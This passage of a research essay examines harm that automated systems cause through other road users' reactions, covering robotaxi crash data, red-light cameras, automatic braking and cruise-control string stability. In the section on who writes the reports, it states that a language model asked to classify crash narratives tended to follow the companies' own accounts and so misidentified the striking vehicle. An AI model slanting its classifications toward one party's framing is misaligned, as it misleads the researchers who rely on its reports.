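In the other case, a rider fell off a minibike in the lane next to a Waymo, and the minibike tumbled into the Waymo's lane and hit the car. The collision did not cause the rider's minor injuries. Waymo still counts this as an injury crash, because someone was hurt in a sequence that included its car and the crash would be counted the same way in the human data. So the rule counts an injury that the Waymo did nothing to cause, even though it leaves out two that probably would not have happened if the Waymo involved had stayed off the freeway.

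Nobody seems to have published a count of no-contact reports for the whole federal file. Understanding AI provides a partial count, from 78 reports of driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In two of them, nothing hit the Waymo. One was the freeway crash, and in the other a vehicle ran into a car two places behind a Waymo. Waymo's downloadable data has a column showing whether its car was both in traffic and hit. A "false" can mean either that nothing hit the car or that it was parked, so a researcher would still have to read the reports.

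Two in 78 is less than 3%. The true share is probably higher, since companies never hear about some of these crashes. Even so, uncounted crashes seem very unlikely to erase Waymo's advantage over human drivers. On Waymo's latest figures, its cars are involved in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for the human benchmark. To close that gap, robotaxis would have to provoke about 4.5 uncounted no-contact crashes for every crash on record, even if human drivers provoked none. Uncounted crashes could matter much more for a narrower question, such as whether a robotaxi that gets confused on a freeway should stop in its lane.

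Waymo could also publish a second figure that includes the no-contact crashes it knows about. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors include researchers from Waymo, the insurance industry and several universities, gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare robotaxis with human drivers. The first is to make the two sets of crash data compatible, as the contact rule does. The second is to test how much any likely remaining bias matters, or to choose the method that makes the robotaxi look less safe. Adding the known no-contact crashes would be such a method, and it would barely change Waymo's figure because they are only two in 78.

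### More crashes from behind, or fewer?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. It compares their crash rates, across eleven crash types, with a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo had far fewer injury crashes overall, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

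The results for rear-end crashes were more mixed. Waymo's cars had 17 fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead than the benchmark predicted for the same distance, but 8 more in which another vehicle hit them from behind. In Phoenix, the increase in crashes from behind was statistically significant.

Kusano and his co-authors reply that the net effect is still a benefit, since 17 fewer crashes into the car ahead and 8 more from behind leave nine fewer rear-end crashes in all. That is the right sum for measuring total harm, but it doesn't show whether the same behaviour causes both changes. If a Waymo avoids hitting the car ahead by braking earlier and harder than people do, that braking may also cause the 8 extra crashes. If it avoids hitting the car ahead because it is never distracted by a phone, and gets hit because it sometimes stops for no good reason, the company could prevent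 the extra crashes without losing the benefit.

Waymo's public figures now cover almost four times as much driving, with 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (707 fewer) and 94% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone (47 fewer). It reports 73 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 139 expected from the benchmark, and this 48% reduction is the smallest for any crash type it lists. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the benchmark's. The published totals do not show how often the Waymo hit the other vehicle and how often it was hit.

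When a crash involving a Waymo sets off an airbag in any vehicle, an airbag in the Waymo goes off only about a fifth of the time, compared with about two-thirds for human drivers in the benchmark. Other vehicles running into the back of Waymos would help to explain the difference, because a front airbag usually goes off in the car that hits something with its front. The figures also suggest that when these crashes are violent, the people in the other vehicle take much of the force.

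Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found contrary evidence on rear-end crashes in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They used federal crash reports to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 crashes might qualify. They then compared the 64 of these that involved driverless Waymos with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

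Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

Kusano and his co-authors find about eight more crashes from behind than expected, while Teoh and colleagues find about nine fewer. Differences in the periods studied can't explain much of this gap, because the two studies cover mostly the same driving. Teoh and colleagues took their Waymo mileage from the earlier study.

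Differences in the human benchmarks do not explain why the two studies' results differ. Kusano and colleagues raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. They also gave more weight to the busy parts of each city, where Waymo drives most and crashes are more common. Teoh and colleagues did neither. Both adjustments make Waymo look better, so without them Kusano's study would have found an even larger rise in crashes from behind.

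The most likely explanation is that the studies use different thresholds for counting a crash. Kusano and his co-authors count any crash in which someone reported an injury, however slight. Teoh and colleagues generally assumed that a person who complained of pain but left the scene would not have called the police. They set aside 209 of the 262 rear-end crashes in their full sample as too minor. A low-speed bump from behind that leaves someone with a sore neck could easily count in Kusano's study but not in Teoh's. If most of the extra crashes are of this kind, both results could be right, with Waymos getting more light hits from behind and fewer hard ones.

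The categories also differ slightly, because Teoh and colleagues' figure for crashes from behind covers only two-vehicle crashes. It leaves out pile-ups, where chains of reactions would appear. The counts are also so small that chance could explain a good part of the difference.

The newer totals can't settle whether Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers' cars, and the answer may depend on how many injuries go unreported. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the benchmark drivers should have been the ones hit in about half of their 139 rear-end injury crashes, or 70. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, the Waymo was the one hit in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Applying that share to Waymo's 73 rear-end injury crashes gives about 63, slightly fewer than the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported injuries, however,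 the benchmark falls from 70 to about 47, and Waymo's cars are hit a third more often than human drivers' cars.

Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt. This is a real safety benefit of robotaxis, at least if they don't add to traffic. But an injury count leaves out some crashes in which a robotaxi is hit from behind and somebody in an ordinary car would have been hurt, so it understates how often other drivers fail to cope with what the robotaxi did.

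### What the robotaxi was doing

Neither comparison shows how many of the crashes from behind were reactions to something unusual the driverless car did. If a robotaxi is hit while waiting at a red light, a human driver would have been stopped there too, and it's hard to name anything the car could reasonably have done differently to prevent the crash.

In the rough breakdown from Understanding AI's review, 48 of the 78 serious crashes involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 13 happened while it was moving, six while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. In the remaining crash, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo.

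So in half of the 48, the Waymo was probably doing what most drivers would have done, although a car that stops fully at a stop sign where others roll through may still surprise the driver behind. The other half includes the more plausible cases of harm through other drivers' reactions. One Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another began to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights for no stated reason. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes when a dog entered the road, and the vehicle behind ran into it.

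These reviewers thought that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, the cars were nearly always too cautious. The reviewers also found the reports broadly consistent with Waymo's claims about its overall safety. Both can be true, because a car can avoid most crashes by being careful and still contribute to a few by stopping unexpectedly.

Teoh and colleagues made a similar judgement across all companies. Among the rear-end crashes that met their threshold, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in about 6%, but they judged that it was probably the primary contributor in about 13%. So they must have held it mainly responsible for a few crashes in which another vehicle ran into it. The numbers are small and the judgements are subjective, but this is one of the few attempts to record which vehicle contributed to a crash separately from which vehicle struck the other.

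Even less evidence is available outside the United States. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seemed to follow. China's government does not publish crash data for robotaxis, so outsiders can't tell how many of those crashes were caused by other drivers' reactions.

### Estimates without mileage

Researchers who want to include companies that don't publish their mileage need another way to estimate how much those companies' vehicles drive. One method, quasi-induced exposure, treats the vehicles that other people run into as a sample of the traffic. If robotaxis make up 1% of traffic, they should be about 1% of the vehicles hit from behind. If they are only 0.1% of the vehicles that hit others, they run into others about a tenth as often as their share of traffic would predict.

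The estimate is the number of rear-end crashes in which a robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead, divided by the number in which a robotaxi was hit from behind. For all drivers together, this ratio is 1, because every two-vehicle rear-end crash involves one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) applied the method to federal crash reports from all reporting companies for 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag, the ratio of striking to being struck was 0.121 for driverless vehicles (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. The ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 under different definitions of a serious crash. Without the dominant company it was 0.143, though that figure is very uncertain.

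The different definitions matter because tows are a poor guide to damage in these records. Across the full set of reports, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight, so a gentle bump from behind that knocks out a sensor can look like a serious crash.

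The ratio of 0.121 implies that robotaxis run into others about an eighth as often as people do only if robotaxis are hit from behind as often as human drivers are. Let s be a robotaxi's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead and b its rate of being hit from behind, both per mile and relative to human drivers. The mileage cancels out, and the ratio equals s/b. If abrupt braking doubled b, s would be 0.242, so robotaxis would hit others about a quarter as often as people do. A fleet that hit others exactly as often as people do, but braked so badly that others hit it eight times as often as they hit human drivers, would have a ratio of 0.125, almost the same as that of the real robotaxis.

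The method is therefore a poor way to study harm through reaction, because it assumes that the number of crashes from behind is normal, which is what such a study needs to find out. Where mileage is available, this assumption is unnecessary. Teoh and colleagues' rates for Waymo give an s of 0.09 and a b of 0.60, a ratio of 0.15. That is close to Jang's result and suggests that the ratio is low mostly because Waymos rarely hit others. But if the 8 extra crashes in the Waymo researchers' study are closer to the truth, b is above 1.

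Jang acknowledges the problem with abrupt braking and looks for signs of it in what the vehicles were doing at impact. In several types of side and intersection crash, driverless vehicles were stationary far more often than human-driven ones in the same position. In same-direction sideswipes, for example, 65% of driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven ones. Rear-end crashes didn't follow this pattern, as 52% of driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Jang concludes that the data don't show the bias in rear-end crashes.

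That check is weak because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, so a fleet that brakes this way might well be stationary at impact less often than other cars. The driverless vehicles were moving in 48% of cases, compared with 35% for the human-driven ones. These figures are consistent with abrupt braking but don't show that it happened.

In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call this method "likely ill-suited" to driverless cars. It was designed for features that affect only some kinds of crash, so that the other kinds could serve as a measure of exposure. Even one such feature, automatic emergency braking, may slightly change how often a car gets hit from behind. An automated driving system controls everything the car does, so it's hard to think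 of any type of crash it leaves unaffected. The researchers add that in the 56.7-million-mile study, the mechanisms of crashes from behind differed noticeably between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones.

### Who writes the reports

The company that operates the robotaxi also writes the account of the crash. To test how much this matters, Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the written accounts into standard categories. He told it to decide which vehicle had struck the other based only on how they made contact, ignoring fault. He then compared its answers with a separate part of the same reports, where the company records which areas of each vehicle were hit.

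According to the contact areas, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 of the crashes. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of those. Using the model's answers would have lowered the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle did the striking from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang attributes the difference to the model drifting towards the companies' accounts of the crashes, and he based his main estimate on the contact areas.

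The contact areas may not always be right, and 26 crashes is a small sample. The wording might also have misled a person less often than it misled the model. But Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of accounts to code who struck whom. They required at least two of the three authors to agree on each case, and discussed the rest. This protects against a mistake by one reader, but not against wording that misleads all three.

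The written accounts also leave things out. Jang took the crashes that his model had classified as too minor to report to the police and checked them against the rest of each report. In 18% of the crashes where an airbag had gone off, the model had classified the crash as too minor and the written account didn't mention the airbag. Companies can also ask for parts of an account to be kept confidential. Understanding AI notes that Tesla withholds almost all the important details, including the entire description of what happened.

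These gaps are more serious for harm through reaction than for ordinary crashes. Contact areas can show that a van hit the back of a robotaxi, but not that the robotaxi had braked for a shadow. In a no-contact crash, the robotaxi has no contact area, and its part in the crash appears only if the company chooses to describe it. Robotaxis carry cameras and other sensors that record much of what happens around them, so the companies often have better evidence than they publish. A standard field for how hard the vehicle braked in the last few seconds before the crash would help more than a longer description.

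### Insurance claims as a measure of contribution

Researchers can also look beyond contact by counting the insurance claims that other people make against a robotaxi's operator. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re led two such studies, with Waymo researchers among his co-authors. Both compared how often Waymo's vehicles and human drivers incurred third-party liability claims for injury and property damage. According to Jang, the first study found substantially lower claim rates for Waymo than for a human benchmark adjusted for zip code. The second also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which tend to have better safety features.

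Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe insurance claims as a "contribution" lens, because a claim gives some indication of who was responsible for the crash as well as who was in it. Insurers record claims against human drivers and robotaxis in much the same way, which avoids most of the trouble that the federal reports have with reporting thresholds. A claim also doesn't strictly require contact. If the cyclist's lawyer can show that the robotaxi's braking made the van swerve, the cyclist may be able to claim against the robotaxi's operator.

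That lawyer would first have to know that a robotaxi was involved. The cyclist saw a van, and the van driver may not have noted which car braked, or may have no video to prove it. The obvious claim, against the van driver, will often succeed. Claims also take time to settle, and an insurer's decision to pay can depend on the evidence, the cost of a dispute and how much either side wants to avoid one.

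The larger problem is that liability claims mostly follow fault. When a tailgater hits a robotaxi that braked for no good reason, the tailgater's insurer will usually pay. Koopman's hypothetical robotaxi, which crashes twice as often as a human driver but is never to blame, would have a perfect claims record. A low claim rate is good evidence that a fleet seldom causes harm for which it can be held liable, but it is little help in measuring the harm it causes that others have to pay for.

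## Before-and-after studies of automatic braking and red-light cameras

Researchers have studied in detail how red-light cameras can cause harm through drivers' reactions. When someone drives through a red light, the camera photographs the number plate, a person checks the picture, and the car's owner gets a fine in the post. To avoid a fine, some drivers who would once have driven through a late yellow brake hard, and some of the drivers behind them don't stop in time.

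Red-light cameras affect safety only through how drivers react to them, so studies don't have to separate direct from indirect effects. The types of crash also help to separate the cameras' benefits from their harms. Cameras should prevent right-angle crashes, in which a driver who runs the light hits someone on the crossing road, and the crashes they cause are mostly rear-end ones.

Most of these cameras are simple automation, although *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) studies some newer ones in China that use machine learning. The cameras are a useful precedent because, unlike a robotaxi, each one stays in one place and starts operating on a known date, so researchers can compare the same intersection before and after that date.

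### The federal study

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covers 132 intersections in seven US cities and counties. A simple before-and-after comparison of crashes would have been misleading because cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. A high crash count is partly due to chance, so the count would probably have fallen even without the cameras, an effect called regression to the mean.

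The researchers dealt with it using a method called empirical Bayes, which has four steps:

1. Using similar intersections without cameras, fit an equation that predicts the number of crashes from the amount of traffic.
2. For each camera intersection, take a weighted average of the predicted and actual crashes in the period before the camera. The weight on the prediction is 1/(1 + P/φ), where P is the predicted number of crashes and φ is larger the more alike the intersections are.
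3. Adjust this average for later changes in traffic and for general trends. The researchers took the trends from intersections without traffic lights, in case the cameras also changed how people drove at other lights.
4. Add up the results for all the sites and compare the total with the crashes that actually happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the equation predicts 9 crashes at an intersection, 17 actually happened, and φ is 3. The prediction gets a weight of 0.25, so the weighted average of 9 and 17 is 15. If crashes were falling by 10% everywhere, the researchers would expect 13.5 without a camera. If 12 happen after the camera is installed, it has reduced crashes by 11%, whereas comparing 17 with 12 directly would give a reduction of 29%.

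The federal researchers found a clear trade-off:

| | Expected without cameras | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −25% |
| Right-angle crashes with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −16% |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +15% |
| Rear-end crashes with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24% |

Rear-end crashes rose in all seven places, by an estimated 7% to 38%, though several of the individual increases could be due to chance. Overall, the cameras prevented 379 right-angle crashes and added 375 rear-end ones, so the number of crashes barely changed. The case for the cameras therefore depends on right-angle crashes being worse than rear-end ones, and right-angle crashes are much more likely to injure someone.

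To compare right-angle and rear-end crashes, the researchers gave each crash a cost. With an injury, a right-angle crash cost $64,468 and a rear-end crash cost $53,659. Without an injury, a right-angle crash cost $8,673 and a rear-end crash cost $11,463. By this measure, the cameras saved about $39,000 per site per year, or $50,000 excluding crashes that only damaged property.

These savings depend partly on how the study grouped injuries. It gave "possible" and definite injuries the same cost, because injuries that look minor to the police often turn out to include expensive whiplash. With this grouping, the estimated cost of rear-end injury crashes rose by only 2.4%, even though rear-end crashes with a definite injury rose by 24%. An estimate that put more weight on definite injuries would probably have shown a smaller net benefit.

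### Less favourable results from Virginia and Houston

Garber, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Red Light Cameras (Photo-Red Enforcement) on Crashes in Virginia*, studied six cities, towns and counties in the north of the state. After adjusting for time and traffic, they found that crashes due to red-light running fell by 42% and rear-end crashes rose by 27%. Rear-end crashes were much more common to begin with, so the total rose by about 12%. When they used the empirical Bayes method instead, they found that red-light-running crashes fell by only 8% and rear-end crashes rose by 42%.

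The cost of crashes rose overall, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the only three fatal crashes in the study. Using police ratings of severity, the cost rose by about $98,000 per intersection per year. Without the fatal crashes, it rose by about $10,000, and the cost of injury crashes alone fell. All three fatal crashes were side-on, a type that sudden stops do not usually cause.

IIHS backed a critique arguing that the Virginia researchers' methods could not isolate the effect of the cameras, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *IIHS Report Rebuts Study that Questioned Red Light Cameras* (2008). Still, studies commonly find a rise in rear-end crashes. Britain's College of Policing puts it at 19%, based on a review of 38 studies. New York City is an exception. Smart Cities Dive reports that, by the city's own count, its camera intersections had 49% fewer rear-end crashes.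 However, the city has had cameras for 30 years, and a raw count over that period could reflect many other changes.

Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, studied what happened when Houston switched off its red-light cameras. In November 2010, the city's voters narrowly approved a ban on the cameras, which covered 66 intersections. The ban applied to every camera at once, so its timing did not depend on whether any one intersection had recently had unusually many or few crashes. Gallagher and Fisher compared the change in crashes at camera intersections with the change at other Houston intersections that had similar crash histories and were at least half a mile from a camera.

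After the ban, right-angle and other angle crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Total crashes fell by 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and there was no sign that the cameras had been preventing injuries. One likely reason is that most people who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started to move. If so, many of the sudden stops that cameras provoke would prevent no crash.

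The exact figures are uncertain. After Houston removed its cameras, its angle crashes hardly changed and its other crashes fell by 28%, compared with camera intersections in Dallas, which kept its cameras. When Gallagher and Fisher chose the intersections using older crash records, they estimated a 10% rise in angle crashes and a 9% fall in other crashes, and neither change was statistically significant.

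In a 2019 appendix, Gallagher and Fisher also criticise empirical Bayes itself. They simulated crashes at intersections with imaginary cameras that had no effect, and the method consistently found a benefit. They attribute this to step 2, which gives the prediction very little weight at busy intersections (about 3% to 6% in another team's study of Houston), so most of the bad luck stays in the average.

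A small weight can be correct, because luck usually makes up a smaller share of a large count. But the method will go wrong if crashes vary more from year to year than it assumes. In San Antonio, which never had cameras, crashes at the intersections that were most dangerous in 2003 had fallen by about half by 2010. Regression to the mean makes cameras look better than they are, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in rear-end crashes and may have hidden some of it.

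### When the car does the braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit something. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police-reported crashes from 22 states to compare cars that had such systems with similar cars that did not. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking at higher speeds ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles rear-ended them 20% more often. The same pattern appears in some of the Waymo data.

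On average, cars hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind. If 200 cars would have been in rear-end crashes without automatic braking, 100 in each position, then about 170 would be with it, 50 hitting the vehicle ahead and 120 being hit from behind. The net reduction is 15%, much less than the 50% reduction in cars hitting the vehicle ahead.

Preventing crashes into the car in front may not inevitably lead to more crashes from behind. Cars with only a warning system were hit from behind 13% less often, perhaps because warned drivers brake earlier and more gently. Cars that braked automatically only at low speeds were hit from behind 12% less often. These low-speed results come from comparing two Volvo models with other luxury cars, so differences between the cars or their owners could explain part of them.

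Whether a car with automatic braking gets hit also depends on the car behind. Suppose there are 100 crashes when neither car has the system, and that Cicchino's two effects simply multiply:

| | Car behind without the system | Car behind with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front without the system | 100 | 50 |
| Car in front with the system | 120 | 60 |

The system in the front car adds 20 crashes if the car behind lacks it, but only 10 if the car behind has it too. The front car brakes the same way in both cases.

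### Why the measurements go out of date

Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, project how much automatic braking would reduce the rear-end crashes that cameras cause. They pooled 35 earlier studies and found that, without automatic braking, cameras increase rear-end crashes by 21% but reduce all crashes by 7% and injury crashes by 19%. They then used crash data from 19 states to estimate how much automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes at traffic lights. Combining the results, they project that the 21% increase would shrink to about 14% if every car had automatic braking.

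IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) estimates that the cameras increase rear-end crashes by 19% when 28% of US cars have automatic braking, and projects that nearly all cars will have it by 2045. The cameras' harm would therefore fall by about a third without any change to the cameras.

This is a calculation, not an observation, and the 14% could be misread. Automatic braking would presumably also prevent rear-end crashes unrelated to cameras. If it prevented the same share of both kinds, cameras would still add 21% to the rear-end crashes that remained, though there would be fewer extra crashes. Hu and Cicchino compared crashes by whether the striking car had automatic braking, so the projection doesn't seem to allow for equipped cars being hit more often.

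The harm a system causes through reactions depends on both the system and the people and systems that react to it. An estimate of the harm from red-light cameras is therefore specific to the cameras, drivers and vehicles studied. The CMF Clearinghouse's *Install red-light cameras* (2009), an entry in a catalogue of road-safety measures, lists a factor of 1.15 for rear-end crashes. This factor comes from the 2005 federal research, which studied traffic when almost no cars could brake automatically. An engineer who used it today would probably predict too many extra crashes.

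Responders can also change their behavior without new technology. Gallagher and Fisher report that cameras in Dallas issued about 66% fewer tickets in their second year than in their first, because drivers had learned where the cameras were. The Federal Highway Administration suggested in 2005 that red-light cameras could be more beneficial if drivers were warned that the car in front might stop suddenly.

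Researchers therefore need to repeat these measurements with a design that can detect the harm. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks, relies partly on quasi-induced exposure. With that method, more crashes from behind would make automatic braking look more effective, just as they would make robotaxis look safer.

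### Can harm to some people be offset by benefits to others?

The federal study's $39,000 is the savings from fewer right-angle crashes minus the cost of extra rear-end crashes. The two kinds of crash mostly involve different people. Better data can't settle whether it is fair to offset one group's injuries against the other's, because that is a moral question.

The best argument for offsetting harm to some people against benefits to others is that nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. Gallagher and Fisher assume in their cost-benefit model that everyone drives and faces the same risks, and that each driver could be either an offender or a victim. On those assumptions, a camera that lowers the total cost of crashes lowers everyone's expected cost, including that of the people who later get hit from behind. Refusing to offset any harm would also rule out a measure that saved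 many lives but caused other people a few bruises.

People face different risks. Half of the 846 people killed in US crashes involving red-light running in 2018 were pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles (Morel, 2020, *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*). A camera protects a pedestrian who never drives and exposes them to almost none of the rear-end risk. In the earlier example of hard braking, by contrast, most of the harm fell on people outside the car.

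Consent and responsibility also matter. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a fine chooses to take a risk, but also imposes it on the driver behind. A city that installs a camera helps cause some injuries and prevents others that would have been the fault of people running red lights. Many people think it is worse to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one.

Compensating the people made worse off would answer some of these objections, but it is hard because nobody can identify them. In the federal study, about one in eight of the rear-end crashes at camera intersections (375 of 2,896) was an extra one, but crash reports would not show which.

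It seems hard to decide whether to install a camera or allow a robotaxi service without a net figure, since ignoring the people it would save is no fairer than ignoring the people it would hurt. But studies should also report the harms and benefits separately, along with the weights used to combine them and, where possible, who bears each. Otherwise a small change in the weights can reverse the result without anyone noticing, as the three deaths in Virginia nearly reversed it.

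A net benefit also doesn't justify harm that could easily be avoided. The Federal Highway Administration found that cameras did the most good at intersections with many right-angle crashes and few rear-end ones. A city could keep much of the benefit and avoid many of the extra rear-end crashes by putting cameras only at such intersections.

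## Driving experiments and simulations with road users who react

Crash records and before-and-after studies show what happened on real roads, but researchers can't rerun a real event with the robotaxi braking more gently. On a test track or in a simulator, they can repeat a manoeuvre, change one detail and see what the cars behind do. How much they learn depends on whether the other drivers are real people, recordings or computer models.

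### How braking travels down a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when it gets too close to the car ahead. Suppose several cars in a line are using it and the first one slows down. If the speed change shrinks as it passes from car to car, engineers call the line "string stable". If it grows, cars far enough back may have to stop for no reason their drivers can see.

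Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, give the condition for stability in terms of gain. If the car ahead repeatedly speeds up and slows down, the gain is the size of the follower's speed swings divided by the size of the leader's. The line is string stable if the gain is at most 1 however fast or slow the swings are:

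|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 for every frequency ω ≥ 0

In their model, the follower's acceleration is k₁(s − η − τv) + k₂Δv, where s is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap at a standstill, τ is the time gap the system tries to keep, v is the follower's speed, and Δv is how much faster the car ahead is going. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the system responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The gain condition simplifies to k₁τ² + 2k₂τ > 2, so longer time gaps and stronger responses both make it easier to meet. With k₁ and k₂ both at 0.5, the left side is 1.03 for a time gap of 0.75 seconds, so the system is unstable, and 8.32 for a time gap of 3.2 seconds, so it is stable.

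Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from 2018 over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a version of the same equation, with a sensor delay added, to each car. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest gap setting. At its shortest setting, one car kept a time gap of about 0.8 seconds. With its other constants unchanged, it would have needed about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition for string stability, even with no sensor delay.

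They then tested seven real, identical cars following a lead car, with cruise control set to its shortest following distance. When the lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one in front. The last dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or by about 23% per car. The fitted equation had predicted a smaller drop, so it may understate the problem.

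Nobody crashed in the test, but watching only the car directly behind the leader would have missed the abrupt slowdown, which happened seven cars back. The car directly behind had to slow only slightly more than the leader did.

Later tests reviewed by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, mostly gave similar results. In Sweden, researchers found that commercial systems took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and that a line of five cars was unstable. Another team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk a collision. Korbmacher and his co-authors think the lines are unstable mainly because manufacturers accept slow responses to make the ride comfortable. Some cars were stable at longer gap settings, unlike those Gunter and colleagues tested.

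The problem seems fixable. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) simulates four cars with better controllers following the recorded motion of a lead car from a test in which commercial systems were unstable, and the waves disappear. In the field experiments in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), one specially controlled car among human drivers on a circular track reduced the variation in speed by 50% to 81%.

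It is less clear whether commercial systems are worse than human drivers, which Gunter and colleagues did not test. In a Japanese experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 25 people driving in a line instead smoothed out small disturbances. A simulated line of cars using Gunter and colleagues' fitted equation turned similar disturbances into six stop-and-go waves. However, this compares real people with simulated machines, and the human run shown in the paper averaged only about 39 km/h. In *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022), speed variations grew only very slightly in a line of seven real automated vehicles driven at 20 and 30 km/h.

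String stability describes changes in speed, which may not lead to crashes. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, simulated emergency braking on a motorway at 130 km/h. They assumed that a driver without a warning system takes 2.5 seconds to respond, and that a driver who can't see past the car ahead has to wait for it to brake. The third car in a line therefore starts braking 5 seconds after the first, after travelling about 180 metres in that time. If sensors warn both drivers, each responds in about 0.85 seconds, and the third car travels about 61 metres before it brakes.

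### How people drive near automated cars

In the cruise-control tests, the gap between cars is a setting, but human drivers choose their own gaps and may choose differently behind an automated car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises three earlier studies, all of which found that people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. In one, a field experiment, drivers also accepted smaller gaps when interacting with the automated car, and the researchers thought people were exploiting its defensive driving. The other two found that drivers behind an automated car also varied their speed more. A game-theoretic analysis predicts similar behaviour, because the best response to a car that always yields is to take the gap.

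If drivers typically leave a shorter gap behind robotaxis, every hard stop by a robotaxi is more dangerous. A comparison of hard and gentle braking would miss this harm, because the following driver chooses the gap before the robotaxi brakes. The evidence from ordinary traffic is weaker than that from the experiments, since robotaxis may spend more of their time on crowded streets where everyone follows closely.

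Drivers also react to the car behind them. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used drone footage of German motorways to compare 1,024 cases in which the vehicle behind a driver was less than a second away with 465 in which it was at least three seconds away. The tailgated drivers stayed closer to the car in front, though they otherwise drove more cautiously. Liu and colleagues matched cases by how the car in front was moving, but dense traffic could still explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, a robotaxi that follows too closely could contribute to a crash between two cars ahead of it.

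### Counting conflicts instead of crashes

The traffic conflict technique, the method in Parker and Zegeer's manual, counts evasive actions to catch danger that crash counts miss. It goes back at least to John Hayward's 1972 "scale of danger" for near misses, and Christer Hydén's Swedish version followed in 1987. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which looks for conflicts in long traffic videos, still cites both.

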